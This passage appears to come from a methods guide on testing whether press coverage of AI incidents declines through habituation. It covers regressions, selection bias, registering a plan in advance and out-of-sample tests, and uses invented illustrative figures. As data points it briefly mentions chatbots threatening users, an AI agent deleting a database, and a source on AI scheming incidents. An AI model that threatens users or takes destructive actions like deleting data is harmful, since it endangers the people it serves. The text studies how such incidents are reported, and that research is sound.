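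| Episode (invented figures) | Earlier similar episodes | Articles if coverage falls 30% a year | Articles if coverage falls 30% per repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023: chatbot threatens users | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| January 2024: chatbot threatens users | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| January 2025: chatbot threatens users | 2 | 49 | 49 |
| January 2025: agent deletes a database | 0 | 49 | 100 |
| July 2025: agent deletes a database | 1 | 41 | 70 |

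Both explanations fit the threats equally well because there was exactly one threat a year. Coverage of the first deleted database can help distinguish them because it was a new kind of harm. That coverage should return to 100 if people had grown used only to threats, but start at 49 if coverage was falling each year regardless of the kind of harm. Habituation should also partly wear off during quiet periods, which the analyst can test by counting only repeats from the previous 12 months.

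Putting date and repetition into the same regression rarely works with so few episodes, because both increase over time. If their correlation is 0.9, each standard error becomes 2.3 times as large. It is usually better to fit a separate model for each and compare the two with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra predictors. Lower values are better, as Green explains, but a difference of one or two points is too small to choose between the models.

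The count of earlier episodes should include those from before 2023, such as Tay's praise of Hitler in 2016, and exclude cases that no outlet covered, since editors and readers could not have grown used to them. Incident databases may omit repeats because they are biased toward novel cases. Mengesha and colleagues note that such biases multiply from one stage of reporting to the next. A case that is half as likely as another to pass each of three stages is an eighth as likely to be listed. If the missing cases are mostly repeats that drew little coverage, habituation will look weaker than it was.

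New kinds of harm are often more severe than familiar ones, so a reaction to severity can look like a rebound from habituation. The strong reaction to the Hugging Face hack in July 2026 is consistent with habituation to chatbot scandals, because the hack was something new, but it is also consistent with a stronger response to graver events. Only reactions to new kinds of harm that are no more severe than the old ones can distinguish these explanations.

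### Combining measures that disagree

Article counts, front-page placement, searches and posts should each have their own analysis, with the same episodes and predictors but a denominator suited to that measure. The AI Incident Database depends on a few submitters, as *From Incidents to Insights* describes, so its number of reports should not be a fifth measure.

Results that look contradictory may be compatible. Suppose articles per episode fell by 30% and posts per episode rose by 20%, each with a standard error of 0.49 on the log scale. The 95% interval for articles runs from a 73% decline to an 83% rise, and the interval for posts runs from a 54% decline to a tripling, so both measures could have stayed the same.

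Comparing the measures within each episode is more precise, because a big story usually draws both many articles and many posts. If the two have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error for the change in posts per article is about 0.31 instead of 0.49. In this example, posts per article rose by 71%, with a 95% interval from a 7% decline to slightly more than a tripling. This result is still inconclusive, but it comes closer than the separate results to showing that press coverage and public attention changed differently.

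When a disagreement is too large for chance, its pattern can suggest where to look.

| Pattern | Possible explanation to check |
|---|---|
| Articles fall, front pages hold steady | Fewer reprints and follow-ups, with the main stories still prominent |
| Articles and front pages fall, searches and posts hold steady | Smaller newsrooms, or editors losing interest before the public |
| Searches fall, everything else holds steady | People asking chatbots instead of searching |
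| Posts fall, everything else holds steady | Users leaving the platform, or worse access to data |
| All four fall | A broad decline in attention, with the cause still open |

Averaging the four measures into one index would hide these patterns. A study that needs a single headline result should name its main measure in advance. For press habituation, articles per episode is the natural choice. Agreement among the four measures is weaker evidence than it seems, because news coverage prompts many of the searches and posts.

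The analyst should also decide in advance how to interpret disagreement between methods. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* used several methods to divide driverless-car incidents into periods, because agreement between them would increase confidence in the result. Two of the methods scored only 0.025 on an index where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper then described the mismatch as meaningful, because one method finds continuous periods and the other groups similar months even if they are not consecutive. That explanation is reasonable, but if agreement would have increased confidence, disagreement should normally reduce it.

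### Limiting the choice of analyses

An analyst could choose among two time windows, two source panels, two severity scores, three treatments of AI news, three ways of handling very large episodes and four measures of attention, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 288 possible analyses. If nothing had changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The risk grows more slowly here because the analyses share the same episodes, but an analyst could still easily find an analysis that supports a preferred answer.

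The driverless-car data show how much such choices can matter. A negative binomial model of incidents by the month they happened showed a significant rise (p = 0.007). A straight-line estimate elsewhere in the same paper showed no significant trend (p = 0.775), and an analysis by the date of the news reports showed a decline. The paper also tested whether reported incidents changed after 17 events, such as fatal crashes and new regulations, and found no significant changes after correcting for the number of tests.

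The best protection is for the analyst to register a date-stamped plan on a public website before counting any articles. The plan should include the rule for selecting episodes, the outlets, the search terms, the severity ratings, the main regression and the treatment of outliers, as well as which result would count against habituation. For 2023 to 2025, registration can't remove all bias, since any analyst already knows which episodes were famous, but it prevents them from changing the method after seeing the result.

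The analyst can then run every reasonable combination of choices and publish all the estimates, with the registered one marked. If 270 of the 288 estimates show a decline, the direction of the trend does not depend on a particular choice. However, all 270 come from the same few episodes, so they are not separate confirmations. If the estimates split according to one choice, such as how AI news is treated, the report should show that split instead of averaging over it. The set should exclude unreasonable analyses, such as counting every article ever written about each episode.

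### Testing the result on 2026

A model that fits 2023 to 2025 may have picked up coincidences of those years, so the analyst tests it on episodes from 2026. They estimate the model on the earlier years, fix its coefficients, and record a predicted article count for each 2026 episode, based on its severity, the company involved and competing news, before counting the actual articles. By December 2026, most of the year's episodes have already happened and some are famous, so a cleaner test would also include episodes from 2027.

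The yearly average is a weak test. Suppose the model predicts a further 22% decline from 2025. The analyst would need about 180 episodes to distinguish that decline from an unchanged level of interest with 80% power, even if the prediction for unchanged interest were exact.

New kinds of harm could provide a much stronger test. In the earlier example, a steady decline of 30% a year predicts 34 articles for a new kind of failure in January 2026, while habituation to repeats predicts 100. About ten such episodes would be enough to distinguish these predictions, again assuming they are exact and the standard deviation is 1.2.

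*Scheming in the wild* can supply candidate incidents from the first ten weeks of 2026, since it did not select incidents by news coverage. The analyst should apply the original inclusion rule to them. Otherwise, the 2026 list might include many small incidents from X that the 2025 list would have missed, which would lower average coverage and seem to confirm the prediction.
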